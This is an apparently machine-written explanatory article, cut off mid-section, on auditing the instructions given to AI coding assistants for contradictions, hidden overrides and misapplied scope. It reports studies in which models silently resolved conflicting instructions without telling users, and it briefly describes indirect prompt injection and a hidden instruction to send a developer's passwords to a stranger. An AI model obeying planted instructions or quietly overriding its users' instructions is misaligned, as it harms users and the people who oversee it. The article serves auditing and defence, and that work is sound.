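# Auditing the instructions given to deployed AI assistants for conflicts, hidden overrides and unintended scope

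## What instructions a deployed assistant receives and what an audit would check

An AI assistant in commercial use, such as one that answers customers' questions or edits a company's code, is a language model inside a larger piece of software. Training gives the model its general habits, but its behaviour in a particular product also depends on text that the software places around the user's request each time the model runs. This text can include the assistant's role, the tools it can call, a project's conventions and preferences the user stated earlier. A contextual instruction is any instruction that enters the model's prompt in this way at run time. The person typing the request often wrote few of these instructions and may not know that the rest exist.

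An audit of such instructions looks for contradictions, hidden text that changes what the assistant does, and rules that apply too broadly or too narrowly. It can involve reading many rules. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 325 rules files from 83 open-source projects and extracted 7,310 rules, or about 88 per project. Most of the 99 practitioners they surveyed said they change rules mainly to correct the AI's mistakes, and they typically add a new prohibition rather than edit an old rule. Old rules therefore stay in the file beside new ones, perhaps without anyone having read them together.

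### How the software assembles a prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. It is a convenient example because Anthropic documents in detail how the agent's instructions are put together. The table shows the main parts.

| Text | Who writes it | When it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The product's developer; whoever launches the program can append to it | At the start |
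| Rules files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The user, colleagues who share the project, or the organisation's administrators | At the start, or when the model works on certain files |
| Skills (folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts) | The user, colleagues, outside publishers or Anthropic | Name and description at the start, the rest on use |
| Memories | The model, from earlier sessions | An index at the start, detailed notes on demand |
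| Tool descriptions | The developer and the makers of connected services | Names of connected tools at the start, full definitions on demand by default |
| User messages | The user | Each turn |

These categories can overlap. Anthropic delivers the content of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, so the model receives a company's coding policy in the same slot as a person's request. The blogger carlpaton (2026) notes in *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* that a server using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking outside tools to an assistant, can supply instructions for the system prompt as well as tools. A developer who connects a database may therefore also add the vendor's instructions to the prompt.

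Developers often speak of "injecting" all this text. Cai and colleagues use the word in its engineering sense, meaning that the tool retrieves the relevant rules and adds them to the context window, the span of text that the model can take in at once. Prompt injection is an attack through the same channel. An outsider plants instructions in material that the assistant will read, hoping that the model will obey them as if they came from the user. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls this indirect prompt injection and lists web pages, tool results and comments on proposed code changes among the places where such instructions can appear. Everything in the table is injected in the engineering sense, and most of it is well-intentioned. An auditor has to examine the well-intentioned text too, since two honest colleagues can write rules that conflict.

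### Three routes into the context

Some instructions are always in the assistant's context. For example, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files from the directory where the user starts it and from every directory above, and concatenates them, so no file replaces another.

Other text loads only when Claude opens certain files. A rule can start with a short header whose `paths` field lists those files. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* gives the example of a rule that all API handlers must validate their input with a library called Zod. The rule's header limits it to `src/api/**` and to files with a particular ending, so it doesn't load in a session spent on documentation.

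The model decides which skills to load for a task, a choice called routing. Anthropic's *Skills overview* calls the loading sequence progressive disclosure. At startup the model receives only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If a task matches a description, the model loads the full instruction file and can then load other files in the skill's folder. Users can bypass routing by typing a skill's name, and a skill's author can prevent the model from invoking the skill on its own.

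The instructions an assistant receives by these routes may differ from what a file's author expects. If someone mistypes the Zod rule's header so that Claude Code cannot parse it, Claude Code ignores the header. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule then applies too widely, loading in every session as if it had no paths. The same mistake makes a skill apply too narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the skill still runs when the user types its name, but the model has no description to match to a request. The user can see the parse error by starting the program in debug mode, but few people do so unless they already suspect a problem.

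How much of an instruction file the model receives depends on the file's length and type. A CLAUDE.md that loads at launch is included in full if it is 4 MiB or smaller; Claude Code skips a larger one entirely. Path-scoped rules and the CLAUDE.md files of subdirectories, which load on demand, have a much lower limit: 40,000 characters in a session with a 200,000-token window, and 150,000 or 200,000 characters, depending on the model, in a session with a million-token window. If a file exceeds the limit, the model receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest, so it lacks the later rules until it does. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the memory index, whichever comes first. When a user has many skills, it keeps the skill listing to about 1% of the context window by dropping the descriptions of the skills the user invokes least. This also removes the words that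 routing relies on to select those skills.

The instructions can also change during a session, even if nobody edits a file. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The project's main CLAUDE.md then reloads from disk. Path-scoped rules drop out and return only when the model touches a matching file again. Invoked skills return in shortened form, limited to the first 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 tokens in total.

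One instruction file can also stop an agent from reading another. Several vendors' agents can share a rules file called AGENTS.md, but by default Claude Code reads it only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above. Anthropic points out that a developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes stops Claude from reading the team's AGENTS.md in their own sessions. The team's file is unchanged, and everyone else's agent still follows it.

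### Conflict, scope and hidden override in one example

Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a rules file for a software platform of more than 35 services. The team added a rule whenever a reviewer caught the agent in a mistake that seemed likely to recur, and the file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in about four weeks. Rule 1, which required `using` declarations for all `IDisposable` types, conflicted with Rule 8, which prohibited the caller from disposing of an `HttpClient` that comes from the factory.

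The terms belong to Microsoft's .NET programming framework. An object is IDisposable if it holds something, such as an open file or a network connection, that the program should release after use. A using declaration releases it automatically at the end of a block of code. HttpClient, the type that programs use to send web requests, is IDisposable. A program can create an HttpClient directly or get one from a factory. In the second case, the framework manages the lifetime of the underlying connection, so the calling code should not.

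Two instructions conflict if at least one situation can arise in which nobody could follow both. Rules 1 and 8 conflict because both apply to an HttpClient that comes from the factory, and one requires what the other forbids. Only Rule 1 applies to other IDisposable objects, such as an open file or an HttpClient that the programmer created directly, so a test suite that never obtained a client from the factory would not detect the conflict.

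The scope of an instruction is the set of situations in which its author means it to apply. Rule 1 as written covers all of D, but its author presumably meant it to cover only D without F, so its application to F is unintended scope. The team fixed the rule by adding a scope qualifier. With wording such as "except HttpClient instances from the factory", Rule 1 covers D∖F, Rule 8 covers F, and no object falls under both. A `paths` header, which limits when a rule loads, could not have separated the two because the same file may well contain both kinds of client. A rule's wording can therefore give it the wrong scope even when it loads in the right places, and the reverse can also happen.

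Aggarwal and Ghalaty report that someone noticed the clash in a code review, and that the team settled it as a factual question about how the framework behaves. Many conflicts can't be settled that way, such as whether an assistant should be brief or explain every step.

Both rules were in a shared file that the whole team could read. If Rule 8 were instead in a skill that a colleague had installed, or in a memory that the model had saved, a developer might know only Rule 1. The agent would leave some clients undisposed, and the developer would have no text to explain why. Rule 8 would then be a hidden override, which is an instruction that the person affected cannot see and that changes what the assistant does, against other instructions or the user's expectation. The definition depends on visibility and effect, so it covers both this technically correct rule and an instruction in the same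 place to copy the developer's passwords to a stranger.

### Why a conflict raises no error

A compiler rejects a program whose declarations contradict each other, but nothing comparable checks a rules file before a language model receives it. The rules are sentences in a prompt, and the model produces output even when they conflict. In the example, the code compiles with or without the using declaration. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration and warns that, if a user's rule and a project's rule conflict, Claude "may follow either one". Vendors' own prompts can also contain conflicts. For example, one coding agent's system prompt gives contradictory instructions about TodoWrite, a to-do list tool.

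A rule that must always hold has to be enforced outside the prompt. Permission settings and hooks (commands that run at fixed moments, such as before each file edit) take effect whether or not the model follows its instructions. But they can enforce only rules that a program can check, and much of any rules file concerns style and judgement.

An instruction hierarchy is a stated order of priority among the sources of instructions. OpenAI publishes one in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when two instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. No user or developer can override the rules at the root and system levels. Below those rules are defaults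 that a request can override. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse.

An order of this kind settles conflicts between levels, but Rules 1 and 8 came from the same team and were in the same file, so they need a tie-break. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explicit instructions override implicit ones within a class, and after that later instructions override earlier ones. If the file lists its rules by number, the second test would correctly favour Rule 8, but only because the team happened to write it later. Aggarwal and Ghalaty use a different convention for overlapping rules, in which the more specific rule subsumes the general one. This gives the right answer whichever rule comes first.

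Claude Code's documentation gives no such order of precedence for rules. Project rules appear later in the context than user rules, but neither set overrides the other. When two skills share a name, Anthropic gives an organisation's skill precedence over a personal one, and a personal one precedence over a project's. This order determines which folder `/deploy` opens, but it doesn't settle what happens when two skills with different names give incompatible directions. Only experiments can show whether models obey a written hierarchy.

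### Ways to audit, and how to judge an audit

A static audit reviews the text of the instructions without running the assistant on a task. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command has the model itself do this review. The model looks for instructions aimed at older models, references to files or commands that do not exist, and files that contradict each other, and it proposes edits without making them. Anthropic states that by default the command covers rules files, skills, custom commands, output styles and subagent definitions (subagents are helper agents to which Claude hands part of a task). That list omits the model's saved memories, the instructions that connected servers supply, and Claude Code's own system prompt, so the audit could miss a conflict between a project rule and any of these.

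A behavioural audit examines what the assistant does, using tests or records of its runs. For skills, Anthropic recommends collecting a few realistic prompts and running each one twice in fresh sessions, once with the skill available and once with it off. The developer should measure separately whether the skill loads on the prompts where it should and whether the output is then as intended. An ablation removes an instruction and reruns the same tasks to see what the instruction was causing. It can reveal effects that nobody would guess from the text, but it covers only the situations the tester thought to include.

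Precision and recall measure how well an audit finds defects. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the audit reports. If a collection contains 30 conflicts and an audit reports 20, of which 15 are real, the audit's precision is 15/20, or 75%, and its recall is 15/30, or 50%.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when an audit compares rules in pairs. A set of n rules contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the 18 rules of Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team make 153 pairs, and the 88 rules of an average project in Cai and colleagues' sample make 3,828. A checker that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a hundred would raise about 38 false alarms in the larger set. If that set held a single real conflict and the checker found it, precision would still be under 3%, and a developer might well stop reading the alarms before reaching the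 real conflict.

Recall is harder to measure because its denominator includes conflicts that nobody has noticed. Aggarwal and Ghalaty found one genuine conflict in their file, but they found it while doing other work, so the file may contain more. To measure recall, an investigator needs a collection whose defects are known in advance, for example because the investigator planted them.

An auditor can put the same four questions to any deployed assistant:

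1. What text is in force? In Claude Code the command `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at launch, and a hook called InstructionsLoaded can log which rules files load, when and why. Someone who uses an assistant through a website commonly has no such list.
2. Is the text consistent? The comparison has to include every source that can be in the context at the same time, whoever wrote it.
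3. When does each instruction apply? The answer depends on its wording and on its loading, as the factory clients and the mistyped header show.
4. Was it followed? A rule's presence in the prompt is weak evidence of compliance. Cai and colleagues checked 160 changes to rules against the projects' own files. On average 49% of the material complied before the change and 72% after it, which left more than a quarter at odds with a rule that the developers had just revised.

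## Searching three coding agents' system prompts for contradictions

Anthropic's prompt-audit command does not cover Claude Code's own system prompt, which most users never see. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) searched that prompt and those of two competing coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, for contradictions. Mason published the study in March 2026 and corrected it in October, withdrawing both safeguards the first version had cited against invented findings.

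Mason took Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt from the software package that Anthropic distributes, and Codex CLI's 298-line prompt from its public code repository. Gemini CLI's code builds its prompt at run time from separate functions, and feature settings determine which sections it includes. Mason wrote a program that turned on every feature and produced a 245-line prompt. Perhaps no user has exactly that combination, so a conflict in this prompt could involve two features that nobody runs together.

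This static audit combines a directed comparison of the blocks in Claude Code's prompt with an open-ended reading of all three prompts by a series of language models.

### Comparing blocks in pairs

For the directed comparison, Mason cut the prompt of Claude Code version 2.1.50 into 56 contiguous blocks and labelled each one by hand. Each block received four labels:

- Tier: whether the block belongs to the system, domain or application level.
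- Category: its subject, such as identity, security, tool usage or workflow.
- Modality: whether it is a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information.
- Scope: the topics or tools it governs.

For example, one block requires the agent always to use TodoWrite, the to-do list tool, so it is labeled a mandate with TodoWrite in its scope. Another block, which describes how to make a commit (a saved set of code changes), forbids using TodoWrite while doing so, and is labeled a prohibition with the same tool in its scope. A simple program can find this pair from the labels alone.

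Mason then applied five rules to pairs of blocks. Two look for overlapping scopes, and the others look for direct contradictions, unclear priorities and unresolved dependencies. Two of the five rules are ordinary code that searches for features such as verbatim duplication. For each of the other three, a language model receives the two blocks and a prompt written for that rule.

Mason counts about 15,680 possible evaluations (56 × 56 × 5), which includes every pair of blocks in both orders and each block paired with itself. If order doesn't matter, there are 56 × 55 / 2 = 1,540 distinct pairs, so five rules need 7,700 evaluations. Filters discard most of these, because a rule about contradictions needs to run only on blocks that share a scope and have suitable modalities. Mason estimates that 100 to 200 evaluations remain, or 1.3% to 2.6% of the 7,700.

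That is a manageable number for one prompt, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of instructions. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger collections, assuming the filters keep the same share of pairs.

| Instructions | Distinct pairs | Evaluations under five rules | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1,540 | 7,700 | 100–200 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 2.5 million | 32,000–65,000 |
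| 5,000 | about 12.5 million | about 62 million | 0.8–1.6 million |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the library of 1,000 instructions would produce roughly 320 to 650 false alarms. The share of pairs left after filtering might well be smaller in a large library, since an instruction about invoices and one about database migrations rarely govern the same thing. But the audit depends more on the labels when the filter removes more pairs. If the labeller forgot to list TodoWrite in the scope of the commit block, the program would never compare the two blocks.

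Mason calls the method exhaustive within its search frame, meaning that if a rule exists for a problem, the method will check every pair of blocks that share a relevant scope. The model may still misjudge a pair.

Comparing pairs can also miss conflicts that involve three instructions. Suppose an agent must write a report that fits on one page, covers every test and gives each test a full paragraph. The agent can meet any two of these requirements, but with forty tests it can't meet all three. There are 27,720 sets of three to check among the 56 blocks, and about 166 million among 1,000 instructions.

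### The 21 patterns in Claude Code's prompt

The directed comparison produced 21 patterns, which Mason calls interference patterns.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use TodoWrite; never use it when committing code |
| Scope overlap | 13 | Three differently worded versions of the rule to read a file before editing it |
| Priority ambiguity | 2 | Advice to run tool calls in parallel; a commit procedure with a fixed order |
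| Implicit dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the editing tools; a general rule prohibits file operations through the command line |

Most of these are not conflicts, because an agent could follow both instructions. The scope overlaps are mainly repetitions. The three versions of the read-before-edit rule agree, but Mason worries that someone will later edit one and forget the others. That is a reasonable warning to give a maintainer, but it describes a risk of future conflict. Mason rates 14 of the 21 patterns as minor.

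The four direct contradictions all concern TodoWrite. The prompt has one instruction to use this tool "VERY frequently" and another to "ALWAYS use" it, but its instructions for commits and for pull requests (proposals to merge code into a project) both forbid using it. Each of the two mandates contradicts each of the two prohibitions, which makes four pairs, although a developer would probably regard them as one defect. Mason suspects that separate teams wrote the general and the specific instructions and that nobody tested them together.

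Mason rates these contradictions critical, a level defined as structurally guaranteed to cause incorrect behaviour. The text alone does not support so strong a rating. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team treated a specific rule as an exception to a general one. An agent that read the prompt this way would skip TodoWrite during commits and use it elsewhere, which is presumably what Anthropic intended. Mason's proposed repair would make the same exception explicit by excluding those workflows from the mandate. Mason also acknowledges that whether a contradiction in the text leads to incorrect behaviour depends on how the model resolves it.

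Mason cites Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) as partial evidence that such defects matter at run time. They found that rules files written by a language model lowered coding agents' success rates and raised their costs by 20–23%. Their study concerned unnecessary requirements in rules files, so it is only indirect evidence about contradictions in a system prompt.

Mason judged 20 of the 21 patterns statically detectable, meaning a program could find them by comparing scopes and modalities, without a language model. According to the paper's main text, the exception involves plan mode, which restricts the agent's file-editing tools. Elsewhere, the prompt prohibits using Bash, the command line, for file operations. These instructions don't contradict each other, but together they may leave the agent with no permitted way to change a file, which Mason calls an undeclared dead zone. Noticing this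 requires knowing that the editing tools and the command line can both change files. If plan mode exists to prevent edits, Anthropic may have wanted the dead zone.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on which pattern can't be detected statically. In the main text it is the plan-mode pattern. The appendix marks that pattern as detectable and instead marks the tension between the prompt's demand for conciseness and the overhead of using TodoWrite as undetectable. The number of detectable patterns is 20 either way. Mason worked alone, and a second labeller would probably have caught the discrepancy.

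Mason says explicitly in the October version that the 21 hand-labelled patterns are both the reported findings and the ground truth for the automated checker, which leaves no independent standard for measuring precision or recall. The figure of 20 out of 21 also assumes that the labels are already correct, and labelling is a large part of the work because it involves deciding, for example, that a paragraph is a prohibition and that it governs TodoWrite.

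These audits also go out of date. Mason recorded 49 sessions over five days in March 2026 and found that, within a version of Claude Code, only the section describing the environment changed, which gives details such as the date and working directory. One audit per version would therefore cover the vendor's prompt. But by version 2.1.71 Anthropic had reorganised the text into sections, added a long passage on memory and moved many tool definitions out of the prompt into a separate field of the request. At least nine of the 13 scope overlaps in the earlier version were between a general rule and a tool's description, so an auditor who read only the main prompt of the later version could miss similar overlaps.

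### Open-ended reading by a series of models

Fixed rules find only the kinds of defect their author anticipated, so Mason also gave each prompt to a series of language models and asked them to read it carefully and note whatever they found interesting. Each model rated its findings as curious, notable, concerning or alarming, listed what it had not explored, and advised whether another model should continue. The next model received all the earlier findings and was told not to repeat them.

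| Agent | Passes | Findings | Rated alarming | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 116 | 12 | $0.236 |
| Codex CLI | 2 | 15 | 0 | $0.012 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 21 | 2 | $0.014 |

Some of the findings are plausible conflicts. Gemini CLI's prompt requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, but it also limits output to fewer than three lines and prohibits "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason considers it impossible to follow these rules together in a task that needs several tool calls. This seems right if the line limit applies to the whole task. If it applies to each message, an agent could follow all the rules by writing one useful sentence before each call.

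Other findings concern omissions. In Claude Code's prompt, the tool that starts helper agents gives them access to every tool, including itself, so going by the prompt alone, a helper could start its own helpers without limit. Mason notes that other mechanisms limit how deep this nesting can go, but that the prompt does not mention them.

Nobody knows how many of the 152 findings are correct. Language models can fabricate observations, and the first version of the paper cited the use of several models and human review as protections against this. Mason withdrew both claims in October. The models could not confirm one another's findings because each had instructions not to repeat earlier ones. Mason had read the findings while sorting them into categories but had not recorded whether any of them were correct. The paper therefore reports no precision figure for the open-ended reading. Mason's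 first item of further work is to judge each finding blind, with a second labeller.

The missing verdicts also make the reported cost incomplete, because someone still has to check the findings. Mason reports $0.27 in API charges, excluding one pass by Claude Opus that a subscription covered, and compares this with less than three minutes of work at the US minimum wage. At one minute per finding, checking all 152 would take about two and a half hours and cost about $18 at the same wage, nearly 70 times the API charges. A real check would often take longer, since the reader has to find the relevant passages and work out how the software behaves. The $0.27 also excludes the time Mason spent labelling the 56 blocks.

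Meeting the stopping rule is weak evidence that the models had found everything. For Claude Code, Mason stopped after three models in a row recommended no further pass, yet those three models contributed 25 of the 116 findings, and one of them found 14. Earlier, the sixth model found only five new items, but the seventh found 20. Mason stopped the Codex and Gemini readings after a single recommendation to stop, and concedes in the October version that those readings could have missed a similar jump in findings.

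Mason's two broader conclusions are also less secure than they first appeared. The original paper concluded that different models notice different kinds of problem, with Kimi K2.5 concentrating on wasted resources and Grok 4.1 on gaps in permissions. But the models were told to look where earlier models had not, which would produce variety even if the same model ran every time. Mason now says that separating these explanations would require an experiment that repeats one model under the same instructions and also changes the order of the models. It would cost less than a dollar. The corrected paper's abstract still presents the difference between models as a result.

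The paper's central conclusion is that a prompt's defects are related to its structure. Mason describes Claude Code's prompt as a monolith with contradictions where subsystems meet, Codex CLI's as flat and mostly consistent, and Gemini CLI's as modular with defects between modules. But the comparison includes only one prompt of each type. Claude Code's prompt is also about five times as long as Codex CLI's and six times as long as Gemini CLI's, and it received ten passes plus the directed comparison. A longer prompt that is examined more closely will tend to yield more findings whatever its structure, and Mason now treats the link between structure and defects as a hypothesis.

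### Saved preferences in Gemini CLI

One of the two alarming findings about Gemini CLI shows how reading the prompt can lead to a wrong conclusion. Users can store preferences with a tool called save_memory. When a conversation grows long, the program replaces the older part with a summary in a fixed format. The instructions for writing the summary describe it as the agent's only memory of what came before. Mason reports that the format has no field for saved memories and concludes that its structure guarantees that summarising will delete them.

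Google's `save_memory` tool writes each fact it saves to a file called GEMINI.md in the user's home directory, according to *Memory Tool (`save_memory`)*. Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* explains that the program sends this file to the model with every prompt. Summarising the conversation doesn't change the file, so a preference loaded from it should still reach the model afterwards.

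Notes by two people who examined the source code in March 2026 are consistent with this. *Gemini CLI Context Management Research* (lin-guanguo, 2026) describes stored memory as part of the system prompt, which the program builds separately from the conversation history. *Gemini CLI context compression* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) quotes a summary format that does have a field for constraints and preferences established by the user, and reports that the program keeps roughly the last 30% of the conversation word for word. Both are personal notes and may describe a different version of the software from the one Mason read.

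A narrower problem may remain for preferences saved halfway through a session. According to Google's page on the memory tool, the program loads saved facts in later sessions, so a new preference might depend on the conversation history until the user reloads the file or starts a new session. A poor summary of that history could lose the preference before then, but the file would still hold it for the next session.

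Mason describes the finding as independently confirmed because Google had filed and fixed a bug in the same part of the program. Google's bug report concerned an infinite loop during summarising, and the fix reordered the steps and added truncation. By Mason's own account, the reviewers did not discuss saved preferences. The report and fix are therefore evidence of a fault in the summarising code, but they don't confirm the specific fault Mason describes.

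The models that flagged the problem had only the text of the prompt, which showed that one format lacked a field but not that another part of the software supplied the same information. To avoid such mistakes, an auditor has to trace how each piece of text reaches the model.

### Can a model notice a conflict that it is resolving?

Mason's main theoretical claim is that "the agent that resolves the conflict cannot be the agent that detects it". Mason argues that a model uses judgement to smooth over contradictory instructions, and that the same judgement prevents it from recognising the contradiction. If so, detection requires an outside reviewer.

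*Arbiter* does not test this claim experimentally, and part of its method gives some reason to doubt it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to read Claude Code's prompt, and Mason lists structural contradictions among the things it focused on. Claude Code runs on Claude models. If those findings are sound, a Claude model can find contradictions in instructions written for Claude, at least when asked to look for them.

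The claim could therefore mean that a model cannot recognise conflicts in instructions of the kind it follows, or only that a model working on a task usually won't report them. Two experiments compare how the same models do at recognising conflicts and at reporting them during a task, and the results support only the weaker reading.

For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 requests for tasks such as emails, stories and plans, and used GPT-4o to add requirements about content, length, format and style. They then appended a requirement that contradicted an earlier one. In one example, an email must contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators revised any conflict that was open to interpretation, such as "be brief" beside a limit of 200 words. This produced 864 requests with a single conflict, which the researchers mixed with conflict-free versions.

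The better models were good at detecting whether a request contained a conflict. On F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. Some models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse than guessing. Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were generally harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two limits on length, but 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required style.

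The researchers then gave the models the conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It could identify most of the conflicts when asked, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, usually by asking for clarification.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) moved the conflict into the system prompt, which is closer to Mason's setting. They assigned a model two opposing personas with equal authority, for example a buyer and a seller, or an assistant that is both risk-seeking and risk-averse. For each of eight such pairs, five small to mid-sized models answered 20 tasks, three times each under every wording of the prompt. When asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers. While doing the tasks,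 they stated the incompatibility in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of conflict in the remaining 42%.

A user can't reliably tell from the answer that a warning is missing, because 35% of the answers that looked like compromises leaned towards one persona. Another language model labelled the answers, and Lee and colleagues caution that its labels may be unreliable in subtle cases. Every pair of personas was designed to conflict, so the 72% measures only recall, and a model that called any two personas incompatible would have scored 100%.

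Models may fail to recognise some conflicts. *IHEval* (2025), which tests whether models prioritise higher-ranking instructions, includes a case in which Claude 3 Sonnet was told to extract the verbs from a message and also to translate a passage into Spanish. It listed the verbs in Spanish. The researchers interpret this as a failure to see that the instructions conflicted, which is the kind of smoothing over that Mason describes. However, the output alone doesn't rule out that the model noticed the conflict and chose to combine the instructions.

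One remedy is to tell the model to check for conflicts before it starts. When He and colleagues added this instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the conflicting requests, up from 1%, but also on 40% of the requests that contained no conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku caught 84% of the conflicts and raised false alarms on 22% of the conflict-free requests.

These tests used equal numbers of conflicting and conflict-free requests, so precision was higher than it would be if conflicts were rarer. GPT-4o's results correspond to 96 correct alarms for every 40 false ones, or a precision of 71%. If only 5 requests in 100 contained a conflict, the model would raise about 5 correct alarms and 38 false ones, and precision would fall to 11%.

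The experiments suggest that a separate review is useful but a different model is not strictly necessary. Anthropic's prompt audit relies on the same assumption, since Claude itself does the checking. A model from another company might still help, because a model that misreads an ambiguous rule when following it could misread it the same way when reviewing it. Mason warns that even models from different companies may share blind spots.

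The detection scores probably also overstate how well these models would find contradictions in a real system prompt. The requests in *ConInstruct* averaged about 139 words, with the contradictory requirement at the end, whereas the two conflicting TodoWrite instructions are in separate parts of a 1,490-line document. However, all the models in these experiments are well behind the strongest ones available in October 2026, which may be better at both detecting and reporting conflicts.

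### Translating rules into logic

Another way to search for contradictions is to translate the rules into formal logic and run them through a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. Let t mean that the agent uses TodoWrite and c mean that it is making a commit. The mandate is t, and the prohibition is c → ¬t, meaning that if the agent is making a commit, it does not use TodoWrite.

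A solver given only these two formulas finds no contradiction, because both are true if the agent uses TodoWrite and isn't making a commit. The auditor has to add c, which states that the agent is making a commit. No value of t then satisfies all three formulas, so the solver reports a contradiction. If the developer changes the mandate to ¬c → t, so that it applies only outside commits, the contradiction disappears.

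In the plan-mode case, the auditor has to supply a fact from outside the prompt before the solver can derive what the instructions jointly forbid. Let p mean that plan mode is on, e that the agent uses an editing tool, s that it edits through the command line and w that it changes a file. If the restriction on editing tools is a complete ban, the two instructions are p → ¬e and ¬s, which are consistent. If the auditor adds w → (e ∨ s), meaning that the agent can change a file only by one of those two routes, the solver can easily derive p → ¬w, meaning that the agent cannot change any file in plan mode.

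A solver can check all the formulas together, so it can also find three-way conflicts that comparing pairs would miss. The formulas are hard to obtain because few developers write rules in logic. Recent systems use a language model to translate the rules into formulas.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) comes closest to an audit of this kind. It translates written policies into Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules, and checks the result for contradictions, redundant rules and surprising conditions under which an action is allowed. Its guarantees apply to the translated policy. According to the paper, the translator may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misrepresent a condition.

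If the translator left out the clause about commits, the formulas would contain no contradiction for the solver to find, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the prompt had none. An invented rule could cause a false alarm. One of the paper's safeguards checks that each relevant requirement has at least one formal rule. This should catch a missing requirement, but a rule with the wrong condition could still pass.

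The translator also has to match passages that refer to the same thing. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), a language model turns each company policy document for customer-service chatbots into declarations, variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input format for solvers. If a translator of this kind created separate variables for "TodoWrite" and "the task list", the solver would treat them as unrelated and would not detect a contradiction between a rule that required one and a rule that forbade the other.

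The choice of logic also affects which contradictions a solver reports. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. This suits policies with general rules and exceptions. But a translator could write "always use TodoWrite" as a default and the ban during commits as an exception to it, and the solver would then report no contradiction. That may be the correct reading, but the translator would have chosen it without telling the developer. The paper also reports gaps in the translations for some of its test domains. When a question arrives, the language model that extracts the facts does not receive the full policy, so it cannot detect a missing clause.

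A solver's output is easier to check than a model's opinion when it includes a concrete case. *MANTRA* (2026), a system for building tests of tool-using agents, compares generated compliance checks with a model of what each tool requires and changes. If the two conflict, the solver returns a sequence of tool calls that shows how, and a developer can judge whether that sequence could really occur. The search covers only sequences up to a fixed length, so it would miss conflicts that need more steps.

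Many instructions in a system prompt, such as "be concise", have no obvious formula. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) introduces a language, Logitext, that leaves such constraints as text. A language model evaluates them while the solver handles the parts with a clear logical structure. This avoids inventing a word limit for "be concise". But a language model would again have to judge the tension between conciseness and TodoWrite's overhead, the one pattern that Mason's appendix lists as needing more than a mechanical check.

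## Loading two skills whose rules clash

Mason showed that Claude Code's prompt both required and forbade TodoWrite during a commit, but a static audit can't show how the agent handles the conflict. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) tested this kind of conflict with skills. They gave a model two skills for the same job, such as writing commit messages, and counted how many of each skill's rules the model's output followed. A developer could easily have such a pair, for example a personal commit-message skill and the team's.

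### Twelve rules, ten of them achievable

The researchers wrote their own skills, which let them decide how the rules in a pair interact. There are 16 pairs, each for a different job. Every skill is a file with six rules and a worked example that follows them, and a small program checks each rule. The table shows the four kinds of rule, with examples from the commit-message pair.

| Kind of rule | Number per skill | Skill A | Skill B |
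|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory: no output can satisfy both | 1 | The subject starts with a type, such as "feat:" | The subject starts with the ticket number |
| Shared: both skills ask for the same thing | 1 | A line stating whether the change was tested | The same line |
| Entangled: both can hold if the output is arranged with care | 1 | The last line is a sign-off | The message ends with a reference line |
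| Exclusive: nothing in the other skill affects it | 3 | For example, a line stating the risk | For example, a line naming the component |

The two skills contain 12 rules, but an output can follow at most ten distinct ones, because one rule appears in both files and two others contradict each other. Razmara and colleagues designated one skill as primary to decide which contradictory rule the output should follow, and they tested every pair with each skill as primary. The best possible output follows all six of the primary skill's rules, plus the other skill's three exclusive rules and its entangled rule. An output that follows only the primary skill's rules therefore scores 60%. For each pair and each choice of primary, the researchers supplied a reference output and used their program to confirm that it follows all ten rules.

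The system prompt contained both files and an instruction to follow every applicable rule of every loaded skill. This removed routing, the step of choosing which skills to load, from the experiment.

### How often one skill displaced the other

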